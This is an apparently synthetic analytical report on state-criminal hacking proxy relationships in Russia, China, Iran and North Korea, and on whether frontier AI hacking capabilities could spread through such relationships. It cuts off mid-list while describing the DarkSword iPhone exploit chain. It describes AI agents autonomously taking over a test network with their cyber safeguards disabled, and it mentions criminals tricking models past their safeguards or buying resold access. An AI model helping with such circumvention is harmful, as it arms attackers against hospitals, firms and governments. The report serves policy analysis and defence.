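# State-criminal proxy relationships as a route for spreading dangerous AI capabilities

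## What is a state-criminal proxy relationship?

In a state-criminal proxy relationship, hackers who commit crime for profit also serve a government that directs them, supports them or knowingly leaves them alone. In 2013 police in Europe arrested the hacker Aleksey Belan at the request of the United States, but he escaped to Russia before he could be extradited. There, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* (2017), two officers of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) used Belan to break into Yahoo, and the group stole information about at least 500 million accounts. Belan also searched users' mail for credit card and gift card numbers, and the officers allegedly gave him inside information that would have helped him avoid detection abroad.

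These are prosecutors' allegations, and an indictment does not prove them. But they show clearly what each side could gain from such a relationship. This report examines whether advanced AI capabilities could spread the same way, from a state to the criminals it works with or from the criminals to the state, and whether any already have. Most of the public evidence comes from Western governments and security companies, and the governments they accuse usually deny it, so the source of each allegation matters throughout.

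### Who counts as a proxy

A cyber proxy is a non-state actor whose hacking serves a state that directs, supports or knowingly tolerates it. In *Cyber Mercenaries*, Maurer (2018) similarly defines a proxy as an intermediary whose operation is "enabled knowingly, actively or passively, by a beneficiary". A government is therefore using a proxy if it knows a gang is working from its territory, could act against it, and gains from not doing so, even if no official ever speaks to the gang.

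Maurer, then a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes three degrees of state involvement. Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, a review of the book, summarises them with examples:

- Delegation: the state hands over tasks and keeps effective control, as the United States does through contracts with companies such as Raytheon and Booz Allen Hamilton.
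- Orchestration: the state gives money or practical help to people who already share its aims, as Iran has done since 2012 with students who had previously hacked on their own account.
- Sanctioning: the state knows and does nothing, as in Russia and other former Soviet countries, where the authorities tolerate criminals who attack targets abroad. ("Sanction" here means to permit. It has nothing to do with economic sanctions.)

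Maurer describes the same scale in his chapter titles as a leash. It is tight for the United States, loose for Iran and Syria, and off in the former Soviet Union.

The labels describe relationships rather than countries, and those relationships can change. In Maurer's account, China tolerated its hackers until about 2003, orchestrated them for the next decade, and has since moved towards delegation. A state's relationship with a single hacker can change too. If the indictment is right, Russia first tolerated Belan by ignoring an Interpol notice, and then gave him work. The labels are also not legal categories. The tests for when a state is legally responsible for a proxy's conduct are demanding, and many relationships that Maurer would call sanctioning fail them.

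Tolerance is hard to prove because it consists of what officials did not do. SWP's *Hand and Glove* (2025), a paper from a German foreign-policy institute, offers indirect evidence from a European database of cyber incidents. Only 3.6 per cent of the incidents that the database traces to Russia hit targets inside Russia. The domestic share is more than eight times as high for the United States and nearly fourteen times as high for EU member states. Some of that gap could arise because the database relies on open reporting and Russian victims may report less. But some criminal software also checks a computer's language settings and deletes itself if the machine appears to be Russian, which is hard to explain unless the criminals are following a rule against attacking Russians. A country that leaves criminals unpunished as long as they attack only foreigners is known as a safe haven.

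### Criminals, contractors, patriots and moonlighters

Criminals are only one kind of proxy. A contractor hacks for a fee, under an agreement that is legal in the contractor's home country. A patriotic hacker acts out of conviction, like the volunteers whom Moscow could mobilise against Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. An intelligence officer who commits crimes for private gain after hours is not strictly a proxy, because the officer already works for the state.

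Criminals differ from other proxies because they have their own income. A state can get their help cheaply, sometimes in exchange for protection alone, but it cannot easily control them by stopping their pay. They can also use, and often sell, anything useful that the state gives them. Because they are already looking for victims, they are more likely than a contractor to misuse a powerful tool.

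In practice these types overlap. SWP describes more than 100 Chinese companies that do contract work connected to the Ministry of State Security, some of which also appear to hack for money. In April 2020 a researcher at one contractor, Sichuan Silence, attacked 81,000 firewalls through a previously unknown flaw, then released ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) when defenders began to clean up. SWP interprets the ransomware as a way to cover the intrusion. In other cases ransomware could be a cover or an employee's attempt to make money before losing access, and the two look alike from the outside.

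State officers can look like private employees, too. US prosecutors allege that Igor Sushchin, one of the two FSB officers in the Yahoo case, worked as head of information security at a Russian investment bank. Groups also change over time. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) places the ransomware gang Conti and the pro-Russian hacktivists of Killnet in a middle ground of tacit approval and shared sympathies, and notes that both have since broken up into successor groups.

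States benefit from this arrangement because it gives them plausible deniability, the ability to disown an operation because no one can convincingly show their role in it. A hacker with a real criminal record provides this better than an invented cover story. SWP makes this point about Belan, whose notoriety was an asset to the FSB. It is therefore often more useful to ask who chose the target and who kept the money in a particular operation than whether the hacker is "really" a criminal or "really" works for the state.

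Hakmeh and colleagues use "cyber proxy" more broadly than this report does, to include companies that rent out servers, provide anonymous connections or launder cryptocurrency, even if they never break into a computer system themselves. Under this report's definition, these companies are suppliers to proxies. They still matter a good deal for AI, because someone who resells access to a powerful model may be more useful to a gang than another hacker.

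### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. A model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed models keep the weights and have customers send requests to the company's servers, where safeguards can block requests for help with an attack. Some closed models are restricted-access, meaning that the developer accepts only approved users because it considers the model's abilities too dangerous for general release.

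A model on its own produces text. An agent framework is the software around it that lets it plan, run tools, read the results and continue for many steps with little human input. In hacking, this can let a model carry out an attack rather than only give advice on one.

An exploit is code or a technique that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. The maker has had zero days to fix the flaw, so even a victim who installs every update is exposed. Sichuan Silence's researcher used a flaw of this kind.

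### When is an AI capability dangerous?

In this report, an AI capability is dangerous if it lets someone do serious harm that they could not otherwise do, or could not do as fast or as often. Speed and frequency matter because a gang that can attack fifty hospitals in the time it used to need for one is more dangerous, even if it has learned nothing new. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI will probably not change what hostile actors want but is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

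The danger of a *transfer* therefore depends on what the recipient could have had anyway. A state adds very little danger by giving a gang a model that the gang could download for free. So the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones matters, and it has been shrinking. On 70 hacking tasks set by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, two open-weight models matched closed frontier models that were four to five months older, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In early 2025 the lag was six to ten months. But the open models did worse on longer attacks against simulated networks, and the institute warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made later in 2026.

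The largest of those jumps so far came to light on 1 December 2026. As the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network built for attack practice. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. This one had no deliberately planted way in and stronger security controls. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models took over the network without human help every time they completed a run:

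| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. No model had finished the institute's earlier range, a small and weakly defended network, until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its 10 attempts.

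The test conditions favored the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into, but nobody has published a figure for how much harder. But the improvement also appeared in a separate evaluation, which the security firm Irregular carried out with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

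At $168 a network, the cost of running the model hardly limits any criminal, but a gang still lacks a model this good that will not refuse its requests. It could try to trick the public version past its safeguards, wait for open-weight models to catch up, or get a model without safeguards from someone who has one, such as a state that had stolen the weights or trained a comparable model itself.

### Beyond hacking

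The known cases of states using criminal proxies almost all involve hacking, so they do not by themselves support the step from hacking to biological weapons that arguments about proxies and AI often make. The closest exception is physical sabotage. SWP cites Western security officials who said in late 2024 that Russian military intelligence had recruited proxies for a plot to plant explosive packages on cargo planes. The plot is evidence that a state will use deniable people for violence, but not that it would give them the means to cause mass death.

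The analogy may also fail for pathogens, because the safe-haven bargain depends on criminals being able to spare the home country. Software can do this by checking for a Russian keyboard, but a pathogen has no equivalent check. Any claim that these relationships would spread biological or other weapons capabilities is thus a fairly speculative inference from how states and hackers behave.

### Three separate claims

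Three claims need separate evidence: that criminals are gaining AI capability, that states are gaining it, and that it passes between them. People who discuss this subject tend to conflate these claims.

There is good evidence that attackers are gaining AI capabilities without a state's help. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency attributed the rise largely to agent frameworks, originally made for authorised security testing, combined with either cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The agency did not say how many of the attackers were criminals. But none of these tools requires help from an intelligence service, and the agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses.

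States are also gaining AI capabilities. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. Anthropic judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible.

Neither fact shows that anything changed hands. Maurer raises this possibility in general terms, arguing that states have reason to control their proxies partly because capabilities might otherwise proliferate. The same risk gives a state reason to withhold its best tools from proxies, since they have aims of their own (economists call this the principal-agent problem). If a gang with known ties to an intelligence service starts using AI agents, the service may have supplied them, or the gang may have downloaded a publicly available model. To tell which, an investigator would need both evidence of a transfer,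 such as a message, a payment or a shared account, and a capability that the gang could not have acquired alone.

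## How do states work with criminal hackers?

In several hacking cases unrelated to AI, investigators have found messages, payments or shared servers that connect a criminal to an intelligence service. Most of the public cases come from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and the arrangements differ considerably by country. In the conference talk *Architecture of Ambiguity*, Leslie (2025) describes Russia's intelligence services as working inside the criminal world, China's as relying on companies and contractors, and Iran's as mobilising people who hack under activist names. He argues that in North Korea the state itself is the main criminal.

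The evidence for links between states and criminal hackers varies in strength. Guilty pleas and convictions are the strongest evidence because they have to stand up in court. An indictment shows only that prosecutors persuaded a grand jury that there was enough evidence to bring charges. Leaked chats and contracts can reveal a lot because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them, but they are often incomplete. Sanctions notices give a government's conclusions but usually leave out the intelligence behind them. Security companies mostly infer a state link from shared servers, similar code and the choice of targets. Hakmeh and colleagues note that these companies claim a state controls a group only when the evidence is overwhelming, and attach a level of confidence to anything weaker.

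### Russia's safe haven

SWP describes Russia's safe haven for criminal hackers as a social contract. Under it, the criminals spare Russian targets, avoid interfering with Russia's strategic interests and occasionally carry out a task for the state. In return, the authorities shield them from extradition. Nobody has produced a written agreement, so the evidence is how the two sides behave.

An early case is Roman Seleznev, who stole credit card data on a large scale. In 2009 American agents travelled to Moscow to watch the FSB arrest him, but his contacts in the FSB warned him and he escaped. Seleznev later admitted that the FSB's cybercrime division had been protecting him. The United States caught him in 2014 while he was on holiday in the Maldives, and a US court sentenced him to 27 years in prison. He was released in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. His admission is good evidence that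 some officers protected him, but weaker evidence of a national policy, because officers who had simply taken bribes would have done the same.

In the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), only 3.6 per cent of Russian attacks hit Russian targets. This is consistent with a bargain between the state and criminal hackers, but does not prove one. China's share is only about twice as high. The figures cover all attacks that analysts trace to a country, including those by its intelligence services, which spy mostly on foreigners, so a country with very active spies would have a low domestic share even if its police arrested every criminal. Victims in Western countries are also richer, which attracts criminals wherever they live. And if analysts treat the fact that an attack spared Russian victims as evidence that it came from Russia, the figure is partly circular.

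Software that deletes itself on Russian computers, such as the Trickbot gang's Ryuk ransomware, is better evidence, because its programmers gave up victims who could have paid. But fear of the local police would explain this about as well as a promise from the FSB would.

### What Russia's services get from criminals

The 2014 Yahoo breach is the best-documented case of Russian officers giving work to a criminal. When the FSB approached Aleksey Belan in January 2014, US prosecutors had already indicted him twice and the FBI had recently added him to its list of most wanted cyber criminals. His handlers were Igor Sushchin and Dmitry Dokuchaev. According to SWP, the case illustrates how the FSB's Centre for Information Security (Centre 18) operates. The centre's official job is to fight cybercrime, but it also uses what it learns about criminal hackers to pick recruits, and it runs its own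 espionage groups. GBH (2017) reported that the officers' unit was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow.

Belan broke into Yahoo itself for the officers. When a target used a different email provider, they could turn to the fourth defendant, Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada and broke into individual mailboxes for a fee. McCord, the acting assistant attorney general who announced the US Department of Justice's charges in 2017, said that the officers "protected, directed, facilitated and paid" the hackers.

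Baratov was the only one of the four whom the United States brought to court. He pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a five-year sentence in 2018, though his lawyers said he had not known he was working for Russian intelligence. Because of his plea, hacking for payment is the best-established part of the case. The allegations against Belan and the two officers have not been tested in court.

*Evil Corp* (2024), a profile by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes how a Moscow gang that extorted $300 million from victims around the world worked with Russian intelligence. The gang's leader, Maksim Yakubets, is the son-in-law of Eduard Benderskiy, a former high-ranking official of Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. According to the agency, Benderskiy used his contacts to help the gang build relationships with intelligence officials, and Yakubets became its main contact with them. Yakubets developed,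 or tried to develop, ties to the FSB, the foreign intelligence service (SVR) and military intelligence (GRU). Before 2019, the Russian services tasked Evil Corp with cyber-attacks and espionage operations against NATO allies. After the United States indicted gang members and imposed sanctions in December 2019, Benderskiy provided senior members with security and made sure the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

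The Record groups Evil Corp with the Yahoo and Trickbot cases as signs of a relationship closer than tacit support. But it is hard to judge how much the gang did for the state. The agency drew on police intelligence, an assessment by the National Cyber Security Centre, security companies' reporting and public material, and it gave no example of an operation. The Star's *Russian ransomware gang worked with Kremlin spies, UK says* (2024) noted that the exact nature of the hacks on NATO allies was unclear. When the US imposed sanctions in 2019, it was only slightly more specific, accusing Yakubets of "acquiring confidential documents" for the Russian state. Outsiders can check the family tie and see that Yakubets was still free in 2024 despite a $5 million reward, but they have to trust the agencies' claim that the state gave the gang tasks.

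The evidence about the Trickbot and Conti gangs comes from their own leaked chats. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026), a sanctions law, attributes both the Trickbot and Conti malware to one group, Wizard Spider. The chats leaked shortly after the gang declared its loyalty to Moscow in February 2022. SWP reports that they revealed contact with the FSB about targeting critics of the regime, beginning no later than spring 2021.

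The chats are valuable because the members wrote them in private, with no reason to help a foreign prosecutor. But they give only the gang's side of the contact, and criminals may exaggerate their connections to impress each other. Britain's National Crime Agency separately says that Vitaly Kovalev, a senior Trickbot figure, had a relationship with the Russian services. The EU sanctioned Kovalev in July 2026 but cited only criminal attacks, including attacks on health care and banks. It has sanctioned other people under the same law for crime alone, so the omission is little evidence for or against such a relationship.

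DanaBot, a program that steals data and loads other malware onto infected computers, may be a criminal tool that reached the state. Krebs on Security (2025) reports from the US indictment that a first version was on sale to criminals from 2018 until June 2020. A second version appeared in January 2021, for use against military, diplomatic and non-governmental organisations in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany. SWP says that data from this espionage version went only to storage in Russia. The US Department of Justice says that DanaBot infected more than 300,000 computers and caused over $50 million in damage.

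The indictment does not name the customers for that version, calling them unindicted co-conspirators, and SWP says only that they were "possibly state actors". Some of their victims' computers were in Russia and Belarus, which breaks the usual rule for criminals, although an intelligence service could have its own reasons to spy at home, for instance on foreign embassies. The claim that criminal developers built a separate tool for spying is well supported, though not yet proven at trial, but it is only suspected that a state received it.

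In other cases the state may have been an ordinary customer. SWP describes a hacking department of the GRU, tracked as Void Blizzard, that specialises in buying stolen passwords to break into foreign ministries and defence companies. In July 2026 the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* said that Russia had used passwords stolen by Lumma Stealer, a program that its developers rent out to criminals, for espionage around the world. The statement does not claim that the developers knew. A purchase like this shows at most that an intelligence service knew about the market, gained from it and left it alone, which is the loosest kind of proxy relationship. It is not evidence that the service directed the thieves.

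The GRU has also used a company as an intermediary with outside hackers. Impuls is registered at a flat in Rostov-on-Don and belongs to Evgeniy Bashev, whom the Council of the European Union identifies as a member of GRU Unit 29155. According to the Council, Impuls arranged cover, servers and payments for the unit's attacks and enabled it to cooperate with "external hacker networks". The sanctions law gives names, addresses and company numbers that anyone can look up, but no details of the payments. The UK government says that the unit worked with cybercriminals, including Impuls, to recruit hackers from Russian universities and academies. It also said that Russian services had directed cybercriminals to collect intelligence in support of the war in Ukraine, but did not name the criminals. In an earlier case, the US Department of Justice charged five Unit 29155 officers and one civilian.

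### China's contractors

Chinese agencies mostly buy from companies. In the system SWP describes, companies and researchers must report the software flaws they find, and hacking competitions supply more. This information goes to the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service, which pays competing contractors to turn the flaws into exploits and, increasingly, to carry out the intrusions as well. Officials whom SWP calls "digital quartermasters" coordinate the tasks. Unlike Russian gangs, these contractors are legal businesses working under contract, but they also have competitors, bills to pay and access to many hacked networks.

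A leak from the contractor i-Soon gave outsiders their best view of this market. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of the company's internal files online, including contracts, sales material and staff chats. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. They alleged that i-Soon billed the government between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Government bureaus ordered some of the jobs, but i-Soon also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau to buy it.

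The second arrangement makes it hard to define the state's responsibility. A company that steals data first and sells it later chooses its own targets and needs no order from an official, but it would have little reason to steal the data if the government were not known to pay for it. The leak and the charges agree, but they aren't fully independent, because the files had been public for a year before the charges appeared.

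Some contractors also steal for themselves. In 2020 American prosecutors charged three men who worked at Chengdu 404, a Chinese security company, over intrusions at more than 100 companies and organisations. The alleged crimes included ransomware and secretly using victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. According to the indictment, one of the men boasted that his connections to the Ministry of State Security would protect him unless something very big happened, and he and an associate agreed to stop hacking targets inside China. If the account is right, China has had its own version of the Russian bargain, at least for people with the right contacts.

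The Sichuan Silence case shows how dangerous a contractor's own decisions can be. The victims of its researcher's firewall attacks in 2020 included an American energy company. The US Treasury said in 2024 that without preventive measures, the ransomware could have made the company's oil rigs malfunction and endangered its workers' lives. SWP argues that the ministry may be accepting such risks without having weighed them, because each contractor decides for itself what is too reckless.

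FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (August 2026) attributes the hacking group QTFY to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a smaller company in the same market, founded in 2018. (CNMF is the Cyber National Mission Force, part of the US military.) The group includes former members of the Chinese armed forces, who use their contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. It has business relationships with units of the Ministry of State Security, and one of those units also signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. QTFY's members also buy and sell exploits and access to hacked networks in circles of freelance hackers.

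QTFY built its own products. QScan searches the internet for weak systems and can attack them with more than 200 exploits. On a single day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. QTRouter passes attacks through commercial proxy services and hijacked internet-connected devices, so that the traffic seems to come from ordinary users nearby. In May 2024 the group stole data from over 300 organisations, including American defence contractors, banks and universities. That September it used zero-days in a product of the software company Ivanti against three US Department of Energy laboratories. The attacks came directly after one of the Chinese hacking exercises in which QTFY plays the attacker. The agencies mention the timing but do not say that the group learned of the flaws during the exercise.

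The most important finding about transfer is that Chinese government staff in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan appear, from technical traces, to have used the QTRouter network alongside QTFY's own staff. If they did, a private company that also trades in stolen access was supplying the state with a working tool. The agencies published long lists of internet addresses that other defenders can check, but no contracts or messages. They do not say who bought the access that QTFY sold. The buyers could have been other contractors, officials or ordinary criminals, and QTFY would be a channel from state-linked hackers to criminals only if criminals were among them. The agencies also say that QTFY has spent the last two years researching AI and building it into its work.

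### Iran's access sellers

In Iran, state-linked hackers have sold criminals access to hacked networks, probably without the state's approval. In August 2024, US agencies issued an advisory about a group that security companies call Pioneer Kitten or Fox Kitten. Its members stole sensitive data in support of the Iranian government. They also broke into American organisations and sold access to ransomware criminals, including affiliates of the gang ALPHV. For a percentage of the ransom, they helped the affiliates lock networks and plan the extortion.

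The group did not tell its partners where it was based. The FBI judged that Tehran had probably not approved the ransomware work either, because the hackers were worried that officials would notice their cryptocurrency. This is an American assessment rather than a court finding, but it is more believable because an accuser would prefer to say that Tehran had approved the work. The case is also a clear example of the principal-agent problem. If powerful AI tools ever reach criminals through a state's hackers, it may be because the hackers want extra money rather than because the government decided to share the tools.

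In another Iranian case, Microsoft found that Cotton Sandstorm, a group within Iran's Revolutionary Guards, used two invented online identities to offer stolen data from an Israeli dating website for sale between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: Nation-States Team Up with Cybercriminals for Attacks*. Microsoft counts this as both a state group using crime for financial gain and part of an influence operation. Embarrassing Israelis may have mattered more to the group than the revenue.

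### North Korea's ransomware partners

North Korea's hackers work for the state, so they are not proxies, but they have foreign criminals as business partners. The hackers steal to pay for the government's other activities. SWP cites an estimate that they took $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, much of it from cryptocurrency businesses. Between 2021 and 2023, Andariel, a group linked to military intelligence, extorted hospitals and other health care organizations in the United States and South Korea. It spent the ransoms on servers, which investigators later saw used in break-ins at armed forces and at companies that work on missiles and uranium processing.

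Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one such partnership in October 2024. Andariel, a North Korean state unit, had broken into a victim's network in May through a compromised account. In September someone entered through the same account, and the Play gang's ransomware followed. Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that Andariel was working with Play. It could not tell whether Andariel had deployed the ransomware as Play's partner or had only sold the gang access to the network.

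With Qilin, the criminals were the suppliers. Moonstone Sleet, another North Korean group, had written its own ransomware, FakePenny, and used it on aerospace and defence organisations after stealing their data. In March 2025 Microsoft said it had also seen the group use Qilin, ransomware that a criminal gang rents out. The group could already extort victims with its own software, but renting may have been more convenient or helped it look like any other customer. Both findings are company assessments based on technical traces, and neither company published any record of messages or payments between the two sides. ITPro's *Microsoft issues warning over “opportunistic” cyber criminals targeting big business* notes that some of North Korea's undercover IT workers abroad have turned to extortion when employers found them out, but that is a separate matter.

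### Who makes the accusations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Western governments and security companies, which can observe some attacks much better than others. They also have reasons to publicise Russian and Chinese operations and to keep quiet about their own side's. Hakmeh and colleagues warn that public reporting captures only a fraction of what happens, so Russia's network of proxies is probably larger than it appears. Any relationships that Western investigators have not looked for must also be underreported.

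Official statements can also make the links sound tighter than they are. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that NATO accused the Kremlin of relying increasingly on a mix of intelligence services, criminal syndicates, technology firms and patriotic hackers. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (EEAS, 2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, uses "ecosystem" for both groups that Russia controls and groups that merely support its aims. This broad usage is reasonable for a sanctions policy, but finding out whether the state gave a particular gang anything requires examining the individual case.

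Microsoft's 2024 annual report said that Russia "appears to have outsourced" some spying to criminals, citing Storm-2049, a criminal group that used widely available malware to get into at least 50 Ukrainian military devices in June 2024. In 2025 the company reported that at least some states were making further use of the criminal world. Its latest *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026), which covers the year to June 2026, finds that criminals and states both work through extensive networks of partners, providers and enablers. This similarity does not establish that the two systems have merged, or that more is passing between them than before.

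According to CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026), the security firm F6 counted at least nine state-aligned hacking groups that used AI tools against Russian companies in 2026. People still directed these operations. F6 reports from a Russian perspective, just as the Western firms report from theirs. Its count shows that Russia is also a victim of such groups, but not that other states protect criminals as Russia does. Volunteer hackers, such as the IT Army of Ukraine, have helped Ukraine, but their motive is patriotism rather than profit.

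Arab News' *UK sanctions senior Russian GRU officers over cyberattacks* reports that Moscow has rejected British accusations as politically motivated and says it poses no threat to Britain. Iran and North Korea also routinely deny hacking other countries. China says it opposes all cyber-attacks, and in 2024 it claimed that Volt Typhoon, which the United States calls a Chinese state operation, was a ransomware gang with no state behind it. Western agencies reject this, but the claim shows why criminals are useful for deniability, since a government can blame a gang for almost any attack once states and gangs use the same methods.

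### What passes in each direction

In these cases, states have given criminals money and protection, and criminals have given states access, tools and skilled people. None of the cases shows a government deliberately giving a gang one of its own hacking tools. A 2024 Microsoft report said that cooperation with states had enabled criminals to obtain and learn new tools and techniques, but Infosecurity Magazine's account of the report includes no example.

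| | From the state's side to criminals or contractors | From criminals or contractors to the state's side |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees for hacked mailboxes: Baratov (guilty plea), i-Soon (leak, indictment) | Little evidence, apart from bribes that some officers may have taken |
| Protection | Seleznev (his own admission); Evil Corp (British police assessment) | Cover for spying: Belan's criminal record (SWP's interpretation) |
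| Access | Iranian hackers to ransomware affiliates (US assessment, probably unapproved); Andariel to Play (company assessment, possible) | Yahoo accounts (indictment); passwords from Lumma Stealer (UK statement) |
| Tools | No specific case | QTRouter (US assessment); Qilin (company assessment); DanaBot's espionage version (indictment, recipient unnamed) |
| People | Former members of the armed forces at QTFY (US assessment) | Belan (indictment); hackers recruited with the help of Impuls (sanctions notices) |

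## How have dangerous tools changed hands before?

Several times in the past decade, hacking tools that governments used or paid for have ended up with other governments and criminals. Here too, no public evidence shows that the original owner deliberately gave one to a gang. Some tools leaked, an insider sold others, and some probably passed through a market that outsiders know little about.

For each tool, it helps to ask who made it, who used it first, where it got out and who used it next. The answers always have gaps. Security companies can catch a tool in use but rarely see the sale, and prosecutors can prove a sale without learning how the buyer used the tool. Facts from one case may not hold in another, but many people have used them to fill gaps in the cases of Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, and Peter Williams, an employee of an American contractor.

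### EternalBlue

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. It worked without anyone opening a link or an attachment, so it was ideal for a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used it for more than five years. Hardly anyone doubts that the agency made the tool, though it has never publicly confirmed this.

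In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish NSA tools and offer others for sale. One of the NSA's tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers posted EternalBlue online for anyone to copy. Within three weeks criminals were using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

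The WannaCry worm followed on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. NotPetya struck on 27 June. The attackers had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. NotPetya also stole passwords from the machines it infected, which let it spread to computers that had Microsoft's fix. The United States and Britain attributed it to Russian military intelligence, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. North Korea and Russia deny responsibility.

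Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, received a nine-year sentence in 2019 for taking home a huge quantity of classified files, but prosecutors never charged him with passing anything to the group. The NSA may also have lost control of its tools more than once. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of other NSA tools about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the Chinese group might have copied them when the NSA used them to attack the group's own network. If so, the group got them without help from anyone inside the NSA.

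### Coruna

In February 2025 Google's security researchers caught parts of an unfamiliar iPhone attack used by a customer of a surveillance company, a business that sells spyware, usually to governments. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes what the researchers found over the rest of that year. The attack came from a kit of 23 exploits in five chains. An attacker needs a chain because an iPhone has several layers of defence. One exploit runs code in the browser, another escapes the browser's restricted area, and others take over the core of the operating system. The victim only had to visit a web page. Together, the chains worked on iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023.

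In the summer of 2025, the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and industrial equipment suppliers. Google attributes this to UNC6353, a group it suspects of spying for Russia. The group attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, UNC6691, a financially motivated group operating from China, had put the whole kit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, and attacked visitors wherever they were. Google learned the kit's name, Coruna, because UNC6691 had mistakenly installed the developers' debugging version in one place.

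These criminals seem to have kept the exploits but changed the payload. Their software searched the victim's notes for phrases such as "bank account" and included modules for 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. Google noted that a surveillance company's spyware would not normally do this. Some of the software's log messages looked as though a language model had written them.

Google could show that three groups had the same kit, but not how any of them got it. It inferred that there was an active market for "second hand" exploits. The age of the flaws fits this. According to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), Apple had already fixed all of them by the time Google saw Coruna in use. Old exploits are of little use to a spy who needs to get into one careful diplomat's phone, but a thief who can try a hundred thousand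 phones can still use them even if most of those phones are up to date. So an owner whose exploits have aged may have good reason to sell them, and less reason to guard them.

The evidence about Coruna's maker points to the United States but is not proof. Kaspersky's *Coruna* traces part of the kit to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company discovered on phones using its own office Wi-Fi. One of Coruna's exploits was an updated version of one from that campaign, and four others shared its code. The programmers also added checks for Apple chips released in autumn 2023, so somebody was still developing the framework after Kaspersky exposed it. Kaspersky did not name a maker, but in 2023 the FSB blamed American intelligence for the campaign.

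Western sources also suggest that the iPhone hacking kit was American. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the phone security company iVerify, who said that the code resembled modules "publicly attributed to the US government". *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that the American military contractor L3Harris probably designed the kit. Two former employees who knew the company's iPhone tools said that its hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. They spoke anonymously, and no published document confirms their account.

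### DarkSword

Coruna was not a one-off. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a newer chain that used six flaws against iOS 18.4 to 18.7, several of them zero-days. The researchers saw it with a series of users in only a few months:

- In early November 2025 an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia, through a website that imitated Snapchat.
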